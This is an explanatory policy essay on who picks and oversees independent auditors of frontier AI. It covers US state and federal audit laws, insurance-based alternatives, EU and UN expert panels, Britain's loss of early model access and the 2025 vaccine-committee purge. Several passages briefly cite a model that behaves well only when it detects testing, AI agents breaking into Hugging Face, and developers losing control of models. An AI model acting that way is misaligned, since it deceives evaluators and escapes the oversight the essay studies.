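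According to Carahsoft, a technology supplier, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send both to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation of the Act and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company that must be audited, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, so a person harmed by an AI system cannot sue under it over a poor audit.

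The FRONTIER Act could displace the Illinois audits. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 315 as one target of the bill's ban on new state auditing duties. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes Illinois's own, less drastic way to avoid duplication. The state can recognise federal rules that are at least as strict as its own, so that a developer need comply only once.

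Connecticut will begin a pilot of independent verification on 1 July 2027 under a broad AI law that its governor signed in May 2026, according to BABL AI, a firm that audits AI systems. The state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five verifiers to check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). LawAI reports that certification would help a company in court but not protect it completely, and that in schemes of this kind the developer would typically choose and pay its verifier.

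Connecticut also requires a policy institute to evaluate the pilot and make recommendations. The institute would learn much more if the department let half of the participating companies choose their verifier and assigned verifiers to the rest at random. If the verifiers chosen by companies found noticeably fewer problems than the assigned ones, legislators elsewhere would have evidence about AI instead of relying on evidence from factories in Gujarat. Virginia has a more modest plan. DLA Piper reports that a new law there, SB 384, directs officials to study whether an IVO system would work.

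### California's SB 813 and AB 1405

SB 813, California's IVO bill, is now law, although LawAI's essay describes it as having failed. A Senate committee held the bill back in May 2025 but passed it the following January. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), which reproduces the legislature's record, shows that the Assembly approved the final version by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August 2026. The Senate agreed the same day, and the governor approved it on 9 September. CIO Dive reports that he signed AB 1405, a companion bill on AI auditors, at the same time.

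The two laws create a basic level of approval and a higher one. AB 1405 applies to anyone who audits the controls that a company needs to comply with state law on AI. From 1 January 2029, auditors must register with the state's Government Operations Agency before selling or carrying out such an audit. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor registers mostly by disclosing its certifications, its methods and the laws it audits under. Members of the public can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor after giving it notice and a chance to respond.

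SB 813 provides the higher level, designation as an independent verification organization (IVO). The agency must write criteria for designating auditors as IVOs by 1 January 2028. Auditors must show that they can assess an AI system's risks and explain how they measure them. The agency must also decide how to suspend or end a designation, for instance after a conflict of interest or a security lapse. But the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) does not require anyone to hire an IVO.

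AB 1405 has unusually concrete rules on conflicts of interest. A registered auditor may not have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though reasonable pay for the audit is allowed. It also may not review controls that it designed or operated, or assign anyone to the audit who worked for the company on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. Nobody on the audit may negotiate for a job at the company until the audit is over, but there is no waiting period after that.

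These rules would have affected some of the evaluators that developers chose in 2026, if their work had counted as audits under the law. Goodfire could not have helped OpenAI correct a model's behaviour and then audited those corrections. Accenture would have had to persuade the agency that selling Claude to thousands of businesses would not reasonably be expected to affect its judgement of Anthropic. For compliance audits, the federal bill bars only a "financial interest" in the other party. Accenture might argue that this means owning shares, not having a sales partnership.

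Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's code instead of California's rules. The state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them, so a large accounting firm would answer to a body that may know very little about AI.

The weak point of AB 1405 and SB 813 is that neither requires a company to publish its audit report. Under AB 1405, the auditor gives the report to the company. An IVO must report each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and funding, but not on what it found at each client. A company could therefore hire one IVO, withhold an unfavourable report, then hire another and publish only the second report. SB 813 does limit what the company gains by this, because if someone later sues, the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

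Developers are also guaranteed a role in writing the qualifications. SB 813 requires the agency to set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency consults labour and consumer groups only "as appropriate". The engineers' knowledge will be useful, but the law gives nurses and patients no equivalent right to a seat.

The table compares the powers under the federal bill and the laws of Illinois and California.

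| Power | FRONTIER Act, for IVOs | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding who is eligible | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Conditions in the Act, apparently with no licence | Government Operations Agency |
| Choosing among them | Developer | Developer | The company, if it wants an audit |
| Barring conflicts | Independence from the AI industry, with details left to regulations | No financial interest in the developer | No relationship likely to impair independence, no review of one's own work, limits on moving between jobs |
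| Receiving the report | Under Secretary and developer at once, then the public in redacted form | Developer, then the public and state officials in redacted form | The company |
| Ending the reviewer's approval | Under Secretary | Apparently nobody, as there is no licence to revoke | Government Operations Agency |

### Shopping for a lenient verifier

LawAI's main objection is that a verifier whose client selects and pays it has a reason to set low standards. A developer can interview three licensed IVOs, ask each how it would weigh a model's benefits against its risks, and hire the one whose answer it likes best. Even if all three are honest, this choice makes the average report more favourable, just as choosing the highest of three house valuations raises the price.

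Licensing more verifiers can make it easier for a developer to find a lenient one. If the Under Secretary licensed only one verifier, every very large developer would have to hire it. With six, a developer would have more methods and opinions to choose from. Supporters of regulatory markets still want many verifiers because they expect competition to improve the tests.

Supporters answer that verifiers will have too much to lose. Fathom wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". The strongest means of holding them accountable is the FRONTIER Act's rule on revoking licences. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence on finding any of the following:

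- The IVO's plan is misleading, or the IVO departs from it in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A change has compromised its independence from the AI industry.
- A model that it verified falls short of acceptable precautions, unless the IVO had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.
- Its methods have become obsolete, or it has broken its other duties under the bill.

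The rule about verified models is the most unusual, because it holds an IVO responsible for results as well as for following procedures. It rewards an IVO for putting a weakness in writing, so a cautious IVO might list every conceivable weakness, which would protect its licence but make the serious ones harder to notice.

An independent verification organization (IVO) would weigh lost business against the risk of punishment, as Gujarat's auditors did. Suppose it earns $10 million a year in profit from each of three developers. If a critical report carries a 60% risk of losing one of them, reporting honestly would cost it $6 million a year on average. Losing its licence would cost it all $30 million a year. The threat of losing its licence would therefore deter a false report only if the report had more than a 20% chance of being discovered.

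That is a high chance for the rare disasters the bill is about. If a hidden weakness has a 2% chance each year of causing a visible catastrophe, the chance that it does so within five years is about 10%. An IVO that cared only about money would keep quiet. With ten clients instead of three, it would have $100 million at stake, and a 6% chance of exposure would be enough to make it speak up. But very few companies spend $10 billion on AI in three years.

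Repeat assessments could make it more likely that a lenient assessment is exposed without a disaster. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an earlier finding. This resembles Gujarat's rechecks, although the bill doesn't require the Under Secretary to order any or to pick cases at random. The Under Secretary can make a developer obtain a second assessment, but the developer might choose another lenient IVO. The Under Secretary can also require a licensed IVO to prepare one, and this power may be broad enough for the government to choose the IVO. Even then, an IVO that hopes to win the developer's next contract has some reason not to contradict the first report.

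Revoking a licence is also difficult if there are few replacements. If there were only two IVOs, shutting one down would leave half of the largest developers without a reviewer, so the Under Secretary might only issue a warning.

Liability, another possible deterrent, is weak in the federal bill. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. A victim would need clear and convincing evidence, and would lose if the IVO had fulfilled its duties and followed the government's rules. If an AI-driven cyberattack cost a hospital chain $2 billion but physically injured no one, the chain could recover nothing from the IVO, even if the IVO had deliberately ignored the weakness that allowed the attack.

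Some protection makes sense, because a single judgment of $1 billion would destroy an organisation as small as METR. Few nonprofits would accept such a risk, and those that did might refuse to certify anything. But the bill could have limited an IVO's liability to several times its annual fees, which would have left a careless IVO with something to lose.

Reputation is a better check on verifiers when their mistakes show up quickly. A verifier that wrongly confirmed that a developer's monitoring was on might be caught within weeks, and other customers would hear about it. But if it underestimates a one-in-a-hundred danger, its record will probably look perfect for years. Even a reputation for leniency might not lose it customers, because those customers are the developers it reviews. Buyers of AI systems could change this by refusing reports from verifiers they distrust, as a hospital chain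 might if its lawyers insisted.

Public reports help buyers to do so, and here the federal bill is much stronger than California's laws. The bill allows redactions to protect trade secrets and security, but also a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". A developer could try to use that phrase to hide a safeguard's failure. The report must describe and justify each redaction, and federal or state law officers can ask the Under Secretary to review one that seems too broad. The Under Secretary and the US attorney general can see the full report.

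Publication can reveal a suspicious pattern, such as an IVO that has never found a serious weakness, but not what a stricter IVO would have found at the same company. Finding that out requires someone other than the developer to send a second IVO. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether IVOs are independent of the industry. These reports could prompt Congress to change the rules, but perhaps only after several years of lenient reviews.

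### Letting insurers choose

LawAI would replace the developer's choice with mandatory liability insurance. Developers would have to insure against the harm their models might cause, and insurers would risk their own capital on their estimates of how likely that harm is. An insurer could have a model evaluated before setting a price, then charge less if it was safer or refuse to cover it if it was dangerous.

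The advantage is that the insurer would lose money by choosing a lenient evaluator. Suppose it offers $1 billion of cover for a disaster whose true chance is 1% a year, so its expected payout is $10 million a year. If a lenient evaluator puts the chance at 0.1%, the insurer will think the expected payout is $1 million and charge far too little. The insurer would bear the loss from this mistake, while an IVO would earn the same fee whichever figure it reported.

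The developer would probably still choose its insurer. It would have a strong incentive to take the cheapest offer, which tends to come from the insurer that has underestimated the risk most. That insurer will eventually pay for its mistake, but a disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 90% chance of not happening in ten years. An underwriter could collect bonuses for selling cheap cover throughout that time and retire before the claim arrived. A state that required insurance would also have to check that insurers held enough capital and charged enough, which would require its own estimate of the risk.

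Pricing is the harder problem. Car insurers see many accidents every year and can work out what a certain kind of driver is likely to cost, but nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes. If five years pass without one, and the risk is the same each year, an insurer can be 95% confident only that the yearly chance is below about 45%. After 30 such years, that upper limit would still be about 10%. In practice, the older years would be weaker evidence of the current risk, because developers keep releasing new models.

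Insurers could learn from smaller accidents. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face caused the kind of harm that a cyber insurer could try to price, and a series of similar incidents would produce useful figures. Those figures would be less useful for estimating the risk that a model helps someone start an epidemic. They also wouldn't solve the problem of simultaneous claims. Insurers usually rely on most of their customers not having accidents at once, but thousands of businesses use the same few models, so one fault could produce thousands of claims on the same day.

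Freedman and Hadfield see verification as the way to make such insurance possible, because insurers currently have no trusted outside assessment of catastrophic AI risks. If they are right, it matters a great deal who picks the verifier, because an insurer that relied on a report from the developer's favourite IVO would build that IVO's optimism into its premiums.

Even an insurer that could price the risk perfectly would not share all the interests of the people at risk. If its policy pays at most $1 billion, it loses the same amount in a $1 billion disaster as in a $100 billion one, so it has no financial reason to pay an evaluator to find out which is more likely. Raising the limit would help, but nobody will insure a loss that would bankrupt the whole industry. The government could promise to cover losses above the limit, which would help the victims but give the insurer no more reason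 to prevent those losses.

Insurers also care about claims, and some harm never leads to one. If the hospital's AI system wrongly sends a patient to the back of the queue and he dies, his family may never learn that the software was involved. They make no claim, so the insurer sees no problem. Before an accident, the insurer wants to know everything that could go wrong with the system, but afterwards its interests may conflict with the family's, because it can save money by arguing that the system was not to blame. An evaluator who works for the insurer might then hesitate to publish evidence that it was.

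The government could avoid some of these faults by licensing verifiers, as in the FRONTIER Act, and letting the insurer pick one. The report would still go to the government and the insurer at the same time, and the developer would pay for the review through its premium. The government would have to choose the verifier for disasters too large to insure. The nurses' union would be a better nominator than the insurer for harms that seldom lead to a claim, because its members would see patients waiting too long even if nobody sued.

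## Expert panels appointed by the European Commission and the United Nations

Under the European Union's AI Act, if the European Commission, the EU's executive, suspects that a model is dangerous, it can choose outside experts itself and have them test it. American laws mostly leave the choice of reviewers to developers. The Commission's AI Office enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT), and a panel of 60 outside experts advises it. The United Nations also has a 40-member panel, but its job is to assess existing research.

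### How the Commission filled its panel

Article 68 of the Act leaves the selection of experts to the Commission (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 68*). Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), candidates put themselves forward by answering a public call. A national authority may vouch for someone's expertise, but the regulation gives no government, company or union a right to nominate anyone or veto a choice. The Commission consults the member states, through the AI Board, only on the number of experts.

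The Commission was slow to appoint its panel, taking nearly a year from opening applications on 16 June 2025 to announcing the panel on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). By comparison, Anthropic announced METR's access 33 days after Amodei's essay.

The Commission had difficulty partly because it had to balance nationalities. Each EU country and each of the other countries in the European Economic Area (Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) should have one to three experts, as long as enough qualified people apply and the panel still covers the necessary subjects. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries. When two candidates are equally good, the Commission must prefer the one whose gender is underrepresented.

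The European Commission lists members from all 27 EU countries, Norway and Iceland, but none from Liechtenstein, presumably because no qualified person applied. Eleven members come from elsewhere, one fewer than the maximum. They include two Americans, two Canadians and one Chinese researcher.

These quotas would have excluded a fourth German, however outstanding, but they ensure that every country has a national on the panel without its government choosing that person. Nationality is only a rough guide to someone's perspective, though. Alessandro Abate counts as one of Italy's three experts although he is a professor at Oxford.

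The rules on independence are stricter than anything in the White House Accord. During their term, experts may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest, their own or a close relative's, that people might reasonably see as a conflict, and the Commission publishes the declarations. American regulators apply much the same test of appearances to financial auditors.

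Most members of the Commission's panel are academics. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair, and the Commission makes both appointments. Other members include Miles Brundage, the head of AVERI, and Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research.

Apollo has a team inside OpenAI, under terms that the two organisations agreed. The regulation mainly covers an expert's own job and contracts, so it is unclear how it applies when an expert's organisation works with a developer. The Commission can keep such a member off tasks that concern that developer. Excluding everyone in this position would be harder, because the Commission has to recruit from the same small field as the developers.

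Some members are also close to the regulator. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that Abate is the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser. If the panel complained that the office had ignored a warning, he would be an adviser to the office his own panel was criticising.

The panel has no seats reserved for people affected by AI. The regulation lists fundamental rights and equality among the kinds of expertise the panel may need, and any three members can ask the chair to arrange a public hearing with outside groups. A nurses' union could therefore give evidence but couldn't nominate a researcher to the panel. The Commission has a separate Advisory Forum for industry, civil society and academia.

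### Raising an alert

The panel's most important power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a model. It can do so if it has reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete risk at EU level or is powerful enough to belong in the Act's "systemic risk" category. The Act presumes that a model belongs in that category if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations.

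Suppose a few members read research suggesting that a new model behaves well only when it can tell that someone is testing it. They would go through these steps:

1. They write an alert that sets out the facts and their reasons. They don't need the AI Office's permission to start.
2. The whole panel votes. An alert needs a simple majority, which means 31 votes on a panel of 60.
3. The AI Office has two weeks to process the complete alert. It either closes the alert or tells the AI Board that it intends to act.
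4. If it acts, it can demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model or ask for changes. The Commission can also put the model in the systemic-risk category, which brings extra duties such as reporting serious incidents.

The panel can start this process, but the AI Office decides the outcome. The regulation doesn't require the office to explain why it closed an alert. The office must, however, give reasons for refusing a request for information, which is the panel's other way of establishing the facts.

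Only a rapporteur, the member whom the Commission has put in charge of a particular task, can request a developer's material, and at least a third of the panel must support the request. If the AI Office decides that the request is necessary and proportionate, the Commission asks the developer for the material. Only the rapporteur and the members assigned to help may see it, for a limited time.

The way the Commission pays experts also favours its own priorities. It pays them for tasks that the AI Office has requested, but an alert is often the panel's own idea. A member could earn a fee for helping the office design a form, but might get nothing for spending three weeks documenting a dangerous model. The money is probably a minor consideration for a salaried professor, but it matters more to an independent researcher. The Commission could fix this cheaply by paying for any alert that a majority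 of the panel supports.

Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can decline to renew. It can dismiss a member who breaks the rules on independence or confidentiality, but the regulation gives it no power to dismiss the whole panel mid-term, as the US health secretary did with a vaccine advisory committee in 2025. The Commission also controls part of what the public learns, because its staff make up the secretariat that publishes the panel's opinions. They can withhold material to protect trade secrets or the "strategic interests of the Union", and a cautious official could interpret the second phrase very broadly.

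The panel has little record to judge so far. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and AI systems that improve themselves. The Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, mentions no alert.

### Evaluators that the developer didn't choose

Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission evaluate a model when the developer's documents don't settle whether the developer is obeying the law, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert. The Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, from the panel or elsewhere, who must meet Article 68's conditions. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever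 is higher.

These evaluators would reach the top grade on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale of independence. Under the regulation, if the Commission asks a panel member to evaluate a model, it must check whether doing so could bias the member's current work for the panel. If it could, the Commission must give that work to a colleague.

The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026. On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, some about safety, security and independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, though one of its vice-presidents reportedly confirmed that they include developers of some of the most advanced models. If the answers are inadequate, an evaluation under Article 92 could follow.

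Routine testing works differently. The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lets developers show that they comply with the AI Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed.

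Under that chapter, a developer whose model poses systemic risks has to find qualified, independent outsiders to evaluate it, in addition to running its own tests. The Commission doesn't send these evaluators or approve them in advance. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators in two cases. The first is if its model is at least about as safe, for the risk in question, as a model that has already been through the Code's process. The second is if it looked early, for example by holding a public call for 20 working days, and still couldn't find anyone qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

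The exception for similar models is understandable, because repeating every test for a minor update would waste the time of scarce evaluators. But the developer is the first to judge that the new model is no more dangerous, and an outside evaluator might have disputed that judgement. A developer could decide that an update does not meaningfully change the risk of cyberattacks, skip the outside test, and then learn from its customers that it was wrong.

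The exception for failed searches reflects a real shortage of qualified evaluators, but it also gives developers a reason not to look very hard. If a company gives evaluators ten days, limits them to a list of approved employees and keeps a veto over their report, the best groups may decline, and the company can say that it tried. The AI Office can question such a claim. It could also close much of the loophole by keeping its own list of qualified evaluators and sending one whenever a developer's search fails. It could start with the reserve list that the regulation already requires the Commission to keep, of suitable experts who didn't get a seat on the panel.

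### Forty names and a single vote

The UN has a more elaborate process for choosing the members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In an August 2025 resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, the General Assembly told the Secretary-General to hold an open call and recommend 40 people. The General Assembly, in which all 193 member states have a vote, would then appoint them.

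The criteria were expertise in AI and related fields, a range of disciplines, and a balance of regions and genders. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff were ineligible. The Secretary-General also had to give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. According to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, the posts are unpaid, which may discourage applicants who can't work for several months without pay.

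More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the UN panel's 40 seats between 25 September and 31 October 2025, and about one in 65 was chosen. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies reviewed the candidates. The panel has 19 women and 21 men from all five of the UN's regional groups, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The members elected two co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Bengio also sits on the EU's panel.

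The Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against it and 2 countries abstaining. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence" and criticized the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen it, according to WTOP News' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report. She also said her government would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. Two of the 40 members are American and two are Chinese; no country can have more than two.

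The complaint about transparency has some merit. The UN published its criteria and named the bodies that reviewed the candidates, but the resolution didn't require it to explain why it chose one candidate over another. The charge of overreach is weaker, since the panel can't tell any country or company what to do. The Assembly had also created the panel by consensus six months earlier, when the same American administration was in office.

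Ukraine and Tunisia were the only countries to abstain. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Its delegate said Neznamov had close links to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

Ukraine's protest had no chance of changing the panel, because the Secretary-General had sent 40 names for 40 seats and the states had to accept or reject the whole list. The Assembly formally appoints the panel, but the Secretary-General chose its members, with advice from three agencies. Separate votes on each person would have let Ukraine make its case properly. They would also have let any large bloc of countries reject scientists it disliked, and a panel acceptable to every bloc might have had little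 to say.

The UN's rules on conflicts of interest are looser than the EU's. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, but the resolution lists no disqualifying interests. Some members come from the private sector, and the limit of two people per employer would allow two employees of the same AI developer. These rules are defensible for a panel that summarises research, since much of the relevant research happens inside companies, but they would be a poor choice for a panel that had to decide whether those companies were telling the truth.

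### Enforcing the law and assessing the evidence

The UN panel's mandate is to review existing research on non-military AI and to publish an annual report that is relevant to policy but doesn't prescribe it. The panel can't inspect companies. If its members read the same worrying research about a model that behaves well only when it is being tested, they could describe it, say how strong the evidence is and issue a special briefing, but they couldn't ask the developer for documents.

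| | EU scientific panel | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members | The Commission | The Secretary-General, with one vote by the Assembly on the whole list |
| Term | Two years, renewable | Three years |
| Removing a member | The Commission, for breaking the rules | No procedure in the resolution |
| Ties to AI developers | No job or contract that could affect independence | Members must disclose them |
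| Getting information from a company | Through the Commission, if the AI Office agrees | No power |
| What can follow from a finding | Information requests, an evaluation or new duties for the developer | Discussion among governments |

The weaker mandate has some advantages. The UN panel doesn't need developers' cooperation, so no developer can punish it by withdrawing access. The UN doesn't review or approve the panel's findings, whereas the Commission decides what to do with every alert from its own experts. The panel's first publications were fairly blunt. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio says that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. The panel has also come close to prescribing policy. Its first thematic report, on AI agents, urged governments to introduce protections before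 researchers fully understand how accidents happen, according to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI, il panel ONU chiede regole subito ai governi*.

The UN panel depends on governments as a group. The resolution gives it no budget beyond the UN's existing resources and invites states, foundations and companies to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. The General Assembly may also decide whether to continue the panel's mandate when it reviews the UN's digital policy in 2027.

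By then fewer governments may support the panel. In November 2026 a committee of the General Assembly approved a resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, and the United States and the European Union objected to it, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russia had drafted the resolution, which supported the panel and the UN's annual dialogue on AI, as РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) reports. European countries had backed the panel's members nine months earlier, so they may well have been objecting to the wording or to Russia's sponsorship rather than to the panel. Still, governments may argue over who gets to support the panel, a risk that METR doesn't face.

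### How Britain lost early access to American models

Britain's government set up its AI Security Institute in 2023 to test the most advanced models. The government appoints and pays the staff, and developers have no say in who is chosen. But Britain has no large AI developer of its own, and the institute gets models before release only through voluntary agreements with companies, nearly all of them American.

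In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until US authorities had judged them secure. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that Anthropic didn't share the latest version of its Mythos model with the institute or explain why. The institute said in a published letter that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1.

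The extent of the block is uncertain. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* points out that British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything else. Most of what the public knows about the American instruction comes from press reports, though the institute's letter is consistent with them.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its position and that developers could again give the institute early access. Reuters repeated the report in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), but got no immediate reply from Trump's spokespeople, OpenAI or Anthropic. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, then confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited a recent summit with King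 Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together.

Officials in Washington, who answer to neither the British public nor the institute, decided to withdraw the institute's access and later to restore it. Neither decision depended on the institute's conduct or the quality of its work, so a better method of choosing its staff would not have helped. When asked how long the new arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on another's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

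The EU is in a stronger position because developers that sell general-purpose models there must obey the Act, and Article 92 makes access a legal duty. But the EU has never tested that duty against an American order. Soares recounts that after the Commission said it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". If the US government told a developer to keep a model away from foreign evaluators, the developer would have to disobey one government or the other. The Commission could fine it for refusing access, but its experts still couldn't test the model.

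## The replacement of the US vaccine advisory committee in 2025

A government that appoints independent reviewers can often dismiss them too. On 9 June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), a panel of outside experts that advises the government on vaccines. Two days later he announced the first replacements. The government appointed both groups, so the case is a good test of the claim that government appointment makes reviewers independent.

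### How the committee worked before 2025

Since 1964 the committee has studied how safe and effective vaccines are and recommended who should get them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public-health agency, then decides whether to adopt its recommendations. Several laws give these recommendations legal effect, as a federal judge explained in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026). Insurers must cover a recommended vaccine at no cost to the patient. The recommendations also affect what public insurance covers for veterans and people on low incomes, and which vaccines the government buys for children.

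A favourable vote is therefore worth a great deal to a manufacturer, which is a good reason not to let manufacturers choose the members. Under the old system, choosing a member took about two years. Officials emailed universities, past members of the committee, and 30 medical and other organisations that worked with it. Anyone could apply online. Applicants sent letters of recommendation and filled in forms about ethics and conflicts of interest. A steering committee examined the applicants in depth and recommended nominees, looking for a balance of specialties such as paediatrics, nursing and consumer issues. The health secretary then appointed the members.

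Many people could propose a candidate, but the system worked only if the secretary was willing to follow it. In court, the government argued that the rules on finding candidates were not binding.

### Kennedy's reason for dismissing everyone

Kennedy accused the old members of having conflicts of interest. He called the committee a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas", according to *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes* (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, 2026).

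Proving this would require evidence about individual members, such as whether any had earned money from a manufacturer and then voted on its products. The department had asked applicants about conflicts, so it could have started by checking each member's form. A form wouldn't prove that a member was impartial, because someone can honestly declare a consulting fee and still favour the company that paid it. But dismissing all 17 would make sense only if each had a serious conflict, or if the department had handled conflicts so badly that nobody could tell who did.

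The way Kennedy chose the new members also casts doubt on his reason for replacing the committee. If money had corrupted the old committee, he should have screened the new members more strictly, but Murphy found that he abandoned the rigorous screening of earlier decades. The department published no official call for candidates, ignored its own online applications and approached a limited number of people over a few months at most.

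In *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit*, Siri defends the dismissals on different grounds, saying the old members were "almost singularly focused on vaccine promotion" and paid little attention to safety. This complaint is about the members' opinions. A rule against conflicts of interest could remove a member who takes fees from a manufacturer, but not one who has studied a vaccine and concluded that children should have it.

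Kennedy also removed representatives of outside medical organisations from the working groups that study the evidence and draft recommendations, calling the organisations "special interest groups". The organisations therefore lost their role in preparing the committee's decisions as well as in finding its members.

### The recommendations that changed

The table lists the changes that medical groups challenged in court. A "routine" recommendation means a doctor should give the vaccine unless there is a reason not to. Under an "individual decision", the doctor and the patient (or the patient's parents) decide case by case.

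| Date | Who made the change | What changed | After the ruling of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Kennedy, without the old committee | The CDC stopped recommending COVID vaccines in pregnancy and made them an individual decision for healthy children | Left in place |
| June 2025 | The new committee | Flu vaccines should no longer contain thimerosal, a preservative | Suspended |
| September 2025 | The new committee | COVID vaccines went from routine to an individual decision | Suspended |
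| December 2025 | The new committee, by 8 votes to 3 | Hepatitis B vaccination became an individual decision for babies whose mothers test negative | Suspended |
| January 2026 | The head of the CDC, without the new committee | The number of routine childhood vaccines fell from 17 to 11 | Suspended |

Kennedy's appointees split in the December vote. But the government made the largest change a month later without going through them, as it had bypassed the committee it inherited.

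Accounts of the new committee's meetings differ sharply. *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health*, from Your Local Epidemiologist, alleges that speakers presented evidence selectively and that CDC scientists could not present their own data. Retsef Levi, one of Kennedy's appointees, said the members had done their best to follow the science and encourage debate about safety, according to *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers*. That article appeared in tdefender, the outlet of Children's Health Defense, a group critical of vaccines that has tried to join the lawsuit.

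### What the courts have decided

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued in July 2025 and later added a challenge to the new appointments. They relied on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which governs the outside committees that advise the executive branch. The Act requires a committee to be "fairly balanced" in its members' points of view and in relation to the work it does. The agency must also prevent inappropriate influence on the committee, whether from special interests such as companies or from the government authority that appoints its members.

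On 16 March 2026 Murphy ruled that the groups would probably win on the question of balance. He found that at most six of the 15 members at the time had meaningful experience of vaccines. Two of those six had joined after the groups filed their motion, so he simply assumed they were qualified. He accepted that many of the others, who included a psychiatrist, a transplant surgeon and an emergency doctor, were experts in their own fields. But the committee's charter calls for knowledge of immunisation, and he reasoned that people without it cannot represent the range of views among those who have it.

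The judge suspended 13 appointments, all of the new committee's votes and the January schedule. He did not reinstate the 17 old members. He also refused to decide which of the new members could stay, because rejecting some of them would have meant choosing the committee, which is the agency's job.

The ruling is preliminary, and it leaves open whether Kennedy improperly influenced the committee. That question matters most to anyone worried about governments capturing their own reviewers, because a minister could comply with the ruling by appointing 17 vaccine experts who were all indebted to him.

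The finding about expertise also depends on limited evidence. The government's lawyers gave the court little more than short biographies from a website, and Murphy acknowledged that fuller evidence might show that some members were better qualified. Levi objected that a judge was not competent to assess scientists' qualifications, but a judge does not need scientific training to compare a person's career with the requirements in a charter.

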